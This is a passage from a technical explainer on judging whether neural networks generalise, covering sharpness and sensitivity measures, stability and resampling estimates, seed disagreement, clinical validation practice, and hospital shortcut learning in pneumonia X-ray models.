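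The Gi-score's average also slightly overstates how well the method works, because the table shows the version with the best average of the eight that Schiff and colleagues tried. They could identify it only after comparing all eight with the true gaps. The versions differed in how they summarised the curve, whether they blended images within or between classes, and whether they blended the images themselves or the first layer's outputs. Schiff and colleagues also combined scores. The best combination averaged 23.62, but it needs the scores of all the networks in a task at once. Another combination reached 24.84 on the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, where everything in the table fails, but only 1.64 on the CINIC-10 networks with batch normalisation. Someone with a new collection of networks cannot know in advance which version will work well on it.

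In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues trained their own networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and measured the gap on test images that they had randomly rotated, shifted or recoloured. They calculated the Gi-score from training images altered in the same way. It scored between 15 and 59 and beat plain accuracy on altered training images in 14 of 16 comparisons. Prediction was easier here because the perturbation matched how the test images differed from the training set.

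### Perturbing the weights

A tester can also perturb the network's weights instead of the images. If the training loss rises quickly when the trained weights change slightly, the network is in a sharp minimum, and if it hardly rises, the minimum is flat. The idea that flat minima generalise better dates from the 1990s. One argument for it is that the weights at a flat minimum can be rounded coarsely without harm, so the network has a shorter description. There are theoretical reasons to expect models with short descriptions to generalise better.

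Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used this idea to explain why networks trained with large batches do worse on new data. They trained each of six networks twice, once with 256 examples per update and once with a tenth of the training set. To measure sharpness, they searched for the point with the highest training loss in a small box around the trained weights, where each weight w could change by at most 0.001 × (|w| + 1). Sharpness is the increase in loss at that point, divided by one plus the original loss and multiplied by 100.

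| Network and data | Test accuracy lost with large batches (points) | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.22 | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 4.57 | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 2.78 | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.98 | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 3.13 | 29.9 | 259 |
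| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 5.27 | 12.8 | 422 |

In all six rows, the network trained with large batches is sharper and less accurate on test data. Comparing sharpness is therefore enough to identify the better of two otherwise similar networks here, but it doesn't show how much better that network is. On MNIST, sharpness increased 167-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while for the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness increased less than ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Three of the remedies that Keskar and colleagues tried, including adversarial training, recovered some of the lost accuracy but still led to fairly sharp minima.

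Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling a network's weights can make its minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions. Their argument concerns networks of rectified units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

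Two networks that generalise equally well can differ greatly in sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights are perturbed. For example, a network with two weights, u and v, outputs uvx for a positive input x. If its only training example has input 1 and target 1, the squared loss is (uv − 1)². With u = v = 1, the loss is zero, and adding 0.01 to v raises it to 0.0001. With u = 100 and v = 0.01, the network computes the same function, so the loss is again zero, but adding 0.01 to v doubles the output and raises the loss to 1.

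Dinh and colleagues prove that the maximum curvature can be increased without limit in this way. Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the connected region with nearly the same loss, but for these networks that volume is always infinite, so every minimum counts as equally flat.

This objection applies to the definitions of sharpness. Keskar and colleagues' measurements still stand, because ordinary training doesn't apply this kind of artificial rescaling. But the objection does show that sharpness can't itself cause poor generalisation, and that comparing it between networks is unreliable when training leaves their weights on different scales. One repair is to measure changes relative to the size of the weights. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) does this by multiplying the curvature by the squared size of a layer's weights. In the example,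 changing v by 1% of its own value raises the loss to 0.0001 in both networks.

### What the large comparisons found

Most papers that introduced a measure tested it on a handful of networks. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks, trained with systematically varied common settings. Some measures failed surprisingly, while others looked promising. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two measures combining sharpness with the size of the weights achieved rank correlations of 0.360 and 0.398 in that study. These correlations are based on pairs of networks that differed in only one setting, such as depth or batch size. A value of 1 means that a measure orders every pair correctly,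 and −1 that it orders every pair wrongly, so the two measures ordered about 68% and 70% of pairs correctly.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures with 1.6 million ranking evaluations. Each measure predicted the wrong direction of change every time in at least one experimental condition. Some measures held up in about 90% of the conditions on SVHN alone, but none was reliable on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A developer who picks a measure because it predicts well on average can't tell whether their own networks fall under a condition where it fails.

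Sensitivity to the input avoids the rescaling problem, because it depends on the function the network computes and not on which weights produce it. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measured how much the predicted class probabilities change when each input value changes slightly, and combined these measurements into one number per image, the Jacobian norm. Among 2,160 networks with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, those with a lower average Jacobian norm tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. Training on random labels raised the norm, and data augmentation lowered it. The relationship between the norm and the gap appeared in all the image datasets they tried.

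This method needs held-out images but not their labels. Novak and colleagues measured the norm at test images and found that networks are much more stable near their training images than elsewhere, so measuring only at training images could understate the sensitivity to new data. They tested only fully connected networks, which are simpler than the ones developers usually use for photographs. The norm is also a poor guide to whether a single image is classified correctly. Like the constant classifier, the network was very stable at some images it misclassified, with norms many orders of magnitude below those at correctly classified images.

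### Scores that change when accuracy does not

Retraining with a slightly different recipe often barely changes a network's test accuracy, and a good measure of generalisation should then barely change too. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many popular measures fail this check. One of their main examples is the path norm, calculated by multiplying the weights along every route from an input to an output, squaring each product, adding the squares and taking the square root. Multiplying one layer and dividing the next by the same factor leaves each product unchanged, so the objection of Dinh and colleagues does not apply to the path norm.

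Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on increasingly large samples of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images. When they used the training algorithm stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the data increased. When they used the Adam algorithm at the same learning rate, the path norm was around 0.1 and had no steady trend. When they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, the path norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by a factor of 10,000 as the data increased. The test error barely differed between these training setups. In another run with Adam, the path norm kept climbing long after the network reached 100% training accuracy.

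A measure can also vary too little. Zhang and Louis tested a well-regarded measure from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the gap using how far training moves a network from a starting assumption. The measure changed much less with the training recipe, but its values were nearly the same for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the test errors on these datasets are very different.

They do recommend one bound, which starts from the probability that random weights would fit the training data. It ranked the three datasets correctly and followed the fall in error as the training set grew. But it ignores the training algorithm and learning rate, so it can't distinguish between two networks of the same design that differ only in how they were trained, which is the kind of comparison the contest was about.

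Zhang and Louis focus on measures that depend on the weights, and their main experiments don't include blended images. Blending acts on the network's outputs, so rescaling the weights can't affect it. Its scores still range from almost 0 to over 40 across tasks, so its unreliability must have another cause.

Cheng and colleagues are more optimistic about weight perturbations, provided that the perturbations are large and that sharpness is considered alongside complexity. They treat the two as separate numbers. If one network is both flatter and simpler than another, it should have the smaller gap, measured in loss instead of accuracy, and they count how often this prediction is wrong.

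For a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, Cheng and colleagues measured complexity by the overall size of the weights. When they used the curvature right at the minimum, the prediction was wrong for 49.5% of such pairs, which is no better than chance. The error rate fell to 3.4% when they instead changed each weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of half its size. Keskar and colleagues, by comparison, moved large weights by about a thousandth of their size. Weight size was a poor measure of complexity when Cheng and colleagues pooled networks of different designs, training algorithms or datasets. Measuring the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs worked better, and together with large perturbations it kept the error rate between 1.7% and 6.6% in all the pooled collections.

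These rates leave out every pair in which one network is flatter and the other simpler, because the method makes no prediction for those pairs. They therefore can't be compared directly with the figure of 76% of pairs in the right order. The method also failed on one design, a WideResNet without batch normalisation, where none of the 16 combinations of measures brought the error rate below 27%. Cheng and colleagues don't know whether better measurements would fix this or whether something besides sharpness and complexity matters there.

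Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, found a clearer limit on where a classical measure from 1976 works. It compares the curvature of the loss with the noise in the gradients, which is how much individual training examples disagree about how the weights should change. A direction in which the loss curves sharply may do no harm if the examples agree about it. Calculating the measure exactly would take nearly 200 terabytes of memory even for a small network such as ResNet-8, so they used approximations. In tests on more than 5,000 networks of 12 designs, the measure tracked the generalisation gap well for networks close to the "neural tangent kernel" regime, in which a network is so wide that training it is almost like fitting a linear model. Away from that regime, the relationship disappeared. Where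 it held, the measure was better than validation loss at keeping promising candidates that a developer might have dropped too early in a search for good settings.

### Why the result is a ranking and not an accuracy

A network's generalisation gap depends on the new data as well as on the network. Two populations of photographs could contain the same images and agree on the labels of every image in the network's training set, but disagree on the labels of half the other images. Training would produce the same network in both cases, and any score based on the weights and the training data would be the same. Yet the network might be right on 90% of new images from one population and about 45% from the other. Such a score can predict the gap only if something beyond the weights and training data makes one population more plausible.

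Small changes to a photograph rarely change what it shows, so a network that reacts strongly to them has probably learned the wrong pattern. Novak and colleagues explain the link between sensitivity and the generalisation gap this way, and they advise care with tasks such as weather forecasting, where small changes may matter.

Bounds on the gap have a related limit. Zhang and Louis cite *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) for the result that a bound for overparameterised networks, which have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, can be close to the true gap in some situations but not in all.

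To turn a score into an accuracy, a developer has to calibrate it. They could train a few dozen similar networks, measure each one's gap on held-out data, fit a line through the scores and gaps, and use it to predict a new network's gap. Cheng and colleagues fit such lines, and in the best cases two numbers account for more than 95% of the variation in the gap. But fitting the lines requires labelled test data. Without other networks to compare it with, a Gi-score of 1/6 is compatible with almost any accuracy.

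A developer who has labels for calibration can also use them to measure accuracy directly. Suppose two networks are right on 85% and 87% of new images, with independent mistakes. The standard deviation of the difference between their measured accuracies on n labelled images is about 0.49/√n. With 300 images, the better network comes out ahead about 76% of the time, which is about as often as the best contest scores order a pair correctly on average. If the networks are five points apart, at 85% and 90%, about 45 images give the same rate. The comparison is rough, because the contest's pairs included both close and distant networks. With the 300 images, the developer could also estimate each network's own accuracy to within about four points.

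## What can be learnt by perturbing the training data instead?

The scores in the previous section are hard to convert into an accuracy because no fixed rule links sharpness or sensitivity to the generalisation gap. There is such a rule for replacing a training example. If a tester replaces one, retrains the model and measures how much the loss on the old example rises, the average rise equals the expected generalisation gap. But the tester needs the old example's label to score the retrained model, which did not train on that example.

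### Why the gap equals the effect of replacing an example

Let S be a training set of n examples z₁, …, zₙ, drawn independently from one distribution, and let A(S) be the model that the training algorithm produces from S. Draw one more example from the same distribution, put it in the place of zᵢ, and call the new set S⁽ⁱ⁾. With a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{generalisation gap}]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{loss}(A(S^{(i)}),z_i)-\text{loss}(A(S),z_i)\bigr]$$

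where 𝔼 is the average over all the examples that could have been drawn. The proof takes three steps:

1. A(S) trained on every zᵢ, so the average of loss(A(S), zᵢ) over i is its training loss.
2. A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) did not train on zᵢ, which is an independent draw from the distribution. For this model zᵢ is a new example, so its expected loss on zᵢ is its expected loss on new data.
3. S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ both consist of n independent draws, so on average the algorithm does equally well with either. The expected loss of A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) on new data is therefore also that of A(S).

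The right-hand side is then the expected loss on new data minus the expected training loss, which is the expected gap.

Bousquet and Elisseeff prove this as a lemma in *Stability and Generalization* (2002) and trace the study of stability back to work by Devroye, Rogers and Wagner in the 1970s. Hardt and Recht call the right-hand side the algorithm's average stability. They measure the change in loss on the replacement instead of on zᵢ. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) shows that the two versions are equal.

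While zᵢ is in the training set, the memoriser labels it with 100% accuracy. Once zᵢ is replaced, the nearest stored example is a different one with its own coin-flip label, so accuracy on zᵢ drops to 50%. The average change is 50 points, which is the true gap. Removing zᵢ without replacing it gives the same result.

The identity holds for any training algorithm and model size, but only on average over training sets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the identity gives no high-probability guarantee for a developer's particular sample.

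The change also has to be measured on the replaced example. Suppose we drop one of the memoriser's 50,000 training examples and compare its answers on new inputs before and after. An answer can change only if the dropped example was the nearest one, which happens for one new input in 50,000, and even then it changes half the time. By this measure the memoriser is almost perfectly stable, despite its 50-point gap between training and validation accuracy.

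Two of Bousquet and Elisseeff's inequalities, one for each kind of stability, limit the average squared difference between an error estimate and the true error to 1/(2n) plus three times an average change in loss. For the training error, the relevant change is on the replaced example. That change is 0.5 for the memoriser, so the limit is about 1.5, which guarantees nothing. The other inequality concerns the leave-one-out error, which the developer measures by leaving out each example in turn, training on the rest and testing on the omitted example. The relevant change is then the change in loss on a new example when one training example is removed. For the memoriser this is 0.00001, so the limit is 0.00001 + 0.00003 = 0.00004, and its square root is 0.0063. The memoriser's leave-one-out error is therefore usually within about 0.6 points of the true 50%, while its training error is 50 points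 too low.

Some algorithms are stable whatever the data. An algorithm's uniform stability is the largest change in loss, on any example, that swapping one training example can cause in any dataset. It is also an upper limit on the expected gap. Hardt and Recht prove that if the loss curves upwards everywhere with curvature at least μ, and changes by at most L per unit change in the weights, a model that minimises the training loss has uniform stability of at most 4L²/(μn). With L = 1, μ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, that is 0.004, however many weights the model has. When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), as it is for many linear models, developers can create the curvature by penalising large weights. The losses of deep networks are not convex, so the theorem does not cover them.

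A stronger penalty makes the model more stable but also holds its weights closer to zero, where it fits the data less well. The extreme case is a constant classifier, whose answers don't depend on its training data, so its expected gap is zero. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues prove in *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting* that stability is necessary and sufficient for learning, but the algorithm must also come close to the lowest possible training loss as the data grow, which the constant classifier does not do.

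### Leave-one-out, cross-validation and the bootstrap

A developer who has only one dataset can estimate the gap by leaving examples out. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that the leave-one-out error is an unbiased estimate of the error of a model trained on n − 1 examples. With thousands of examples, training on one fewer rarely matters, but the developer has to train n models.

An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong on one dataset. Suppose the labels are coin flips and the algorithm always predicts the more common label in its training data. If a dataset has 50 examples of each class, leaving one out puts its class in the minority, 49 to 50, so the model predicts the other class and is wrong. This happens for every example, so the leave-one-out accuracy is 0%. About 8% of datasets of 100 coin flips are evenly split. In the rest, the leave-one-out accuracy is above 50%, and the average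 over all datasets is exactly 50%, consistent with the theorem.

Cross-validation leaves out a larger group in each round, so it needs fewer models. Because each model trains on less data, the estimate is usually slightly pessimistic. For example, five-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples measures the accuracy of models trained on 800.

The bootstrap draws n examples at random from the n available, putting each one back before the next draw. Some examples appear several times, and on average about 36.8% don't appear. To correct training accuracy for optimism, the developer trains a model on this sample and subtracts its accuracy on the full original dataset from its accuracy on the sample. The developer repeats this a few hundred times, averages the differences to estimate the optimism, and subtracts that estimate from the final model's training accuracy. Medical statisticians often use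 this method for small regression models, because the final model can then train on every patient.

The bootstrap optimism correction fails for the memoriser. A memoriser trained on a bootstrap sample scores 100% on that sample. On the original data it is right on the 63.2% of examples it has stored and on half of the rest, or 81.6% in total. The estimated optimism is therefore 18.4 points instead of 50, and the corrected accuracy is 81.6% for a model that is no better than guessing. The correction is too small because most of the original data were also in the sample. Scoring each model only on the examples missing from its sample gives the right answer, 50%. The ".632+" estimator, which Bradley Efron and Robert Tibshirani proposed in *Improvements on Cross-Validation* (1997), mixes this score with the training accuracy and gives the training accuracy less weight the more the model overfits.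 For the memoriser that weight is zero, so the estimate is again 50%.

All these methods get their information about new data from labelled examples that the model being scored did not train on. Ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples holds out all 1,000 labels, 100 at a time. Resampling therefore makes better use of scarce labels than a single split, but it still depends on held-out data and shares its usual weaknesses, including near-copies of examples on both sides of the split.

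### Shuffling the labels

A label permutation test shuffles the labels among the training examples, repeats all of the training and cross-validation, and records the accuracy. After 999 shuffles, the p-value is the share of the 1,000 accuracies, including the one from the true labels, that are at least as high as the true-label accuracy.

Rejecting the null hypothesis that inputs and labels are unrelated shows that the inputs carry some information about the labels, possibly very little. With 10,000 examples in two equal classes, cross-validated accuracies on shuffled labels have a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. An accuracy of 52% is then four standard deviations above chance, and the p-value will almost certainly be 0.001, the lowest possible with 999 shuffles. But the model is wrong on 48% of new examples. With only 20 examples, a model that gets 13 right has a p-value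 of about 0.13, even if its true accuracy is 70%.

The test needs a score from held-out labels, because it is useless with training accuracy. The memoriser gets 100% with the true labels and with every shuffle, so its p-value is 1. A neural network that can fit random labels gives the same result.

Label shuffling does not detect leakage either. The memoriser scored 95% when most of its validation items were near-copies of training items. After shuffling, copies no longer reliably share a label, so the score falls to about 50% and the test gives its smallest possible p-value. Rejecting the null hypothesis is correct, because the copies do share labels in the original data, but the model is still guessing on new items. If the copies are several recordings from one patient, the tester can avoid this by shuffling labels between patients instead of between recordings.

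### Retraining with another random seed

One kind of retraining appears to give an error rate without held-out labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds and counted how often each pair disagreed on unlabelled test images. The disagreement rate was close to the test error. This match isn't guaranteed, because two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images could disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of them.

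Their work builds on a 2020 study by Nakkiran and Bansal, which found the same near-equality for networks trained on separate training sets, a method that needs twice as many labels. The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, averaged over 100 models.

| What differs between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
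| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The methods in the last two rows need no extra labelled data, and in those rows the disagreement rate is about three points too low. Across many networks trained on the same data, test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement, so if two networks disagree on 10% of images, a developer could expect an error of 10% to 13%. Disagreement therefore gives a direct estimate of accuracy, which the Gi-score and the sharpness measures can't provide. It also ranked the networks well. Among networks that all used data augmentation, or all did without it, its rank correlation with test error was around 0.6, which means it put about 80% of pairs in the right order.

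Jiang and colleagues prove that the rate at which two trained networks disagree equals their error rate on average if the ensemble of all networks that training could produce is calibrated. An ensemble is calibrated if, when a share q of the networks assigns an image to a class, the image belongs to that class with probability q. Suppose 90% of the networks call each image in some group a cat, in a problem with two classes. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an image with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 90% of these images are cats. The 10% of networks that disagree with the majority are wrong on the cats, and the other 90% are wrong on the remaining images. The average error is therefore also 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, and the same calculation works for any q.

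The memoriser does not meet the condition. It has no random seed, so retraining it on the same data gives the same model, and the disagreement is zero even though the error is 50%. The ensemble is unanimous on every image but right on only half of them. Two memorisers trained on separate coin-flip datasets disagree on half of all new inputs, which matches their error, but this test requires a second labelled dataset.

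In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) argue that the method is circular. They show that the expected disagreement is the ensemble's own prediction of its error rate, so using it to estimate the true error assumes that the ensemble's confidence is justified. Checking that assumption on a new dataset requires labels, which a developer could use to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that the assumption may be safe when the new data come from the training distribution.

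Kirsch and Gal tested that suggestion with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, even on CIFAR-10's own test set, and it was worse still on CINIC-10, which mixes in images from another source. The calibration condition is therefore least reliable where the error is high. But test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the method seems to work better than the calibration theorem predicts, and nobody has a reliable account of when it will stop working.

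Earlier studies of disagreement had used only networks with almost no training error. Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, included other networks and found that disagreement was close to test error on only one of their three datasets. They suggest measuring how much the predicted probabilities differ between runs, instead of counting how often their answers differ. In ten comparisons on images and text, this measure predicted the gap in loss with an average error between 0.09 and 0.27, on a scale where values near 1 are very poor. A sharpness measure had errors between 0.21 and 0.98. But turning these differences into a gap again required a line fitted to other models with known gaps. The measure also did not work for comparing networks trained at different constant learning rates unless the weights were averaged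 over the last part of training, because a high learning rate makes the final weights noisier.

Networks can also agree on the wrong answer. In *Task Discovery*, Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) searched for ways of labelling CIFAR-10 images that networks learn consistently across seeds. They found many that have little to do with what the pictures show, including one that appears to depend on the background. They then split the images so that the link between such a labelling and the true classes was reversed between the training and test sets. Test accuracy was 41%, against 78% with a random split of the same size. In two-class versions, the networks learnt the discovered labelling instead of the true classes and got every test image wrong. Agreement between seeds does not reveal this, because the networks learn the same wrong rule. The split is an artificial distribution shift, but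 it shows that networks can be consistent for reasons unrelated to the intended task.

A similar problem arises with language models, even without retraining. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) compares a model's answers to reworded versions of the same question and points out that a model can be unanimous and wrong. Fine-tuning a model on its own consensus answers lowered its accuracy. Comparing different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found that how improbable an answer was under a second model gave a better warning of mistakes than the first model's own uncertainty. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies that were both wrong on about 22% of a benchmark's questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87%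 of those. Counting disagreements would miss nearly all of these errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors.

### Internal and external validation

Medical statisticians have debated for decades how much resampling can show. In their terms, internal validation estimates how well a model predicts for patients like those in the development data, usually by cross-validation or the bootstrap. External validation tests the finished model on patients from elsewhere or from a later period.

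Ewout Steyerberg and Frank Harrell, in *Prediction models need appropriate internal, internal–external, and external validation* (2016), defend thorough internal validation and criticise setting aside a random part of a small dataset. If 500 patients include 50 who died, holding out a third of them leaves about 17 deaths for the test. If the model identifies 80% of the patients who will die, the margin of error on that figure is about 19 percentage points either way, and the model is also trained on a third less data. If the dataset were large enough for the split to give a precise estimate, training accuracy would hardly be optimistic anyway, at least for a simple regression model. Steyerberg and Harrell recommend the bootstrap, with every modelling step repeated in each round, and argue that it would have predicted many failed external validations.

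But a bootstrap sample contains only patients from the original hospitals, so it can't show how the model performs where doctors record symptoms differently. Steyerberg and Harrell therefore also recommend internal–external validation, in which the developer leaves out a whole hospital, study or period in each round, then trains the final model on all the data. This perturbation resembles the change the model will face in use, but it also needs labels from the part left out.

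In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (2023), Richard Riley and Gary Collins use the bootstrap to measure the stability of predictions, not their accuracy. They repeat the whole development process on many bootstrap samples and compare the risks that the resulting models predict for the same patient. Models developed from small datasets can have similar average accuracy and still predict very different risks for one patient, which matters if a doctor uses the predicted risk to decide on treatment.

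Chemists found that leave-one-out tests can also mislead. They predict a molecule's biological activity from numerical descriptions of its structure and often report q², which is one minus the ratio of the squared leave-one-out errors to the squared deviations from the average activity. Many took a q² above 0.5 as proof that a model could predict. In *Beware of q²!* (2002), Alexander Golbraikh and Alexander Tropsha found that a high q² did not imply accurate predictions for molecules never used to build the model. They concluded that a high q² is necessary but not sufficient for a good model.

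One cause of such failures is choosing the descriptors before the leave-one-out test. If a chemist has 30 molecules and 1,000 meaningless descriptors, the best descriptor will typically, by chance, have a correlation of almost 0.6 with activity. Leaving out one molecule at a time and refitting the line still gives a q² of about 0.2, and selecting several descriptors together can raise it much further. The chemist leaves out each molecule when fitting the line that predicts it, but has already used its activity to choose the descriptor. Choosing the descriptors again in each round, without the left-out molecule, removes this bias.

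Bin Yu and Karl Kumbier call for both held-out data and perturbation tests in *Veridical data science* (2020). The analyst first discards models that predict held-out data poorly, then tests whether the conclusions hold under reasonable changes to the data and to the analyst's own choices, such as how to clean the data and which kind of model to use. Checking prediction first removes models that are stable but useless, such as a classifier that gives every input the same label.

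TRIPOD+AI (Collins et al., 2024) is a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models that use regression or machine learning. Its 27-item checklist covers how researchers used the data for development and evaluation, which internal validation method they chose, and how they handled differences in performance between clusters such as hospitals. It does not set a required accuracy or prescribe a method.

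## Do artificial perturbations predict failure on data from a new source?

A validation set from the hospitals that supplied the training data shares those hospitals' peculiarities. If one of these correlates with the label, a model that relies on it, which researchers call shortcut learning, can do as well on the validation set as on the training set. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable scanner that leaves a mark on the image, and the mark appears on 95% of images with pneumonia and 5% of images without it. If half the images show pneumonia, a model that uses only the mark has 95% accuracy on both the training and validation data, so the gap is zero. On similarly balanced data from a hospital that uses the same scanner for everyone, its accuracy is 50%.

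The validation set correctly estimated accuracy on new patients from the same hospital. In a perturbation test, a tester can erase the mark and leave the rest of the image alone to see whether the model relies on it, but only if the tester knows about the mark.

### Pneumonia detectors in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospital network. They trained a neural network on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC (how often it ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without) was 0.931 on new patients from those two institutions and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

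The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH, the two training sources. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the joint test set therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would correctly order 73% of random pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. It would tie another 25%, where both patients come from the same source. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

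The network could have used the same rule, because the hospital system can be identified from the image. A second network, trained to identify it, was right on 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

To test whether differences in pneumonia rates encourage the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. All five had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the rate at each source varied between datasets.

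| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The five networks' ranking at Indiana was the reverse of their ranking on held-out data, so a developer who chose by held-out AUC would have picked the worst one for Indiana. The Indiana ranking is uncertain because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there. The drop in AUC from held-out data to Indiana is clearer, because it was statistically significant for all four unbalanced datasets and absent for the balanced one.

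A perturbation test might not have caught this. Masking the metal token would have removed one clue, but when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital is simpler and works better here. The network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients, far below the 0.931 on the two combined, so much of its joint performance came from telling the hospitals apart. This check needs no new labels, but the hospital each image came from must have been recorded.

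Such records may not be detailed enough. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers had to look through the images by hand to learn why the network could tell them apart. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours.

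A new source can also be the same institution at another time. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.76 for a network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The AUC fell to 0.67 on a second dataset, which came from the same institution but covered a longer period.

### Models that held-out data cannot tell apart

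Using the shortcut improved accuracy on the unbalanced hospital data, so any accurate network would tend to learn it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe another cause of failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out accuracy. If those models behave differently on other data, the behaviour the developer gets depends on chance.

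They trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, varying only the random elements of the final training stage. They tested all the copies on artificially altered images and on ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

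| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the accuracies of the 50 ResNet copies are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst differ by about half a percentage point on the validation set and 11 points on pixelated images. A larger validation set wouldn't help predict the gap on pixelated images, because the copies are about equally accurate on ImageNet's distribution. Their small differences in validation accuracy didn't clearly correlate with their accuracy on the altered images. Accuracy on one kind of alteration didn't clearly predict accuracy on another either, so a copy that does well on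 pixelated images may do poorly on blurred ones.

The best argument for perturbation tests is that they reveal differences between models that held-out data doesn't. But the variation between seeds was much smaller on ObjectNet's real photographs than on pixelated images, so a large difference between seeds in a perturbation test may matter much less on a new collection of photographs.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem with a real change of camera. They fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only the random starting weights. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera type supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference in variation was larger than sampling noise would explain (p =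 0.007).

Other training choices have a similar effect. *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compared face classifiers trained with different settings. The spread in their accuracy was about three times as large on a second face dataset as on the original.

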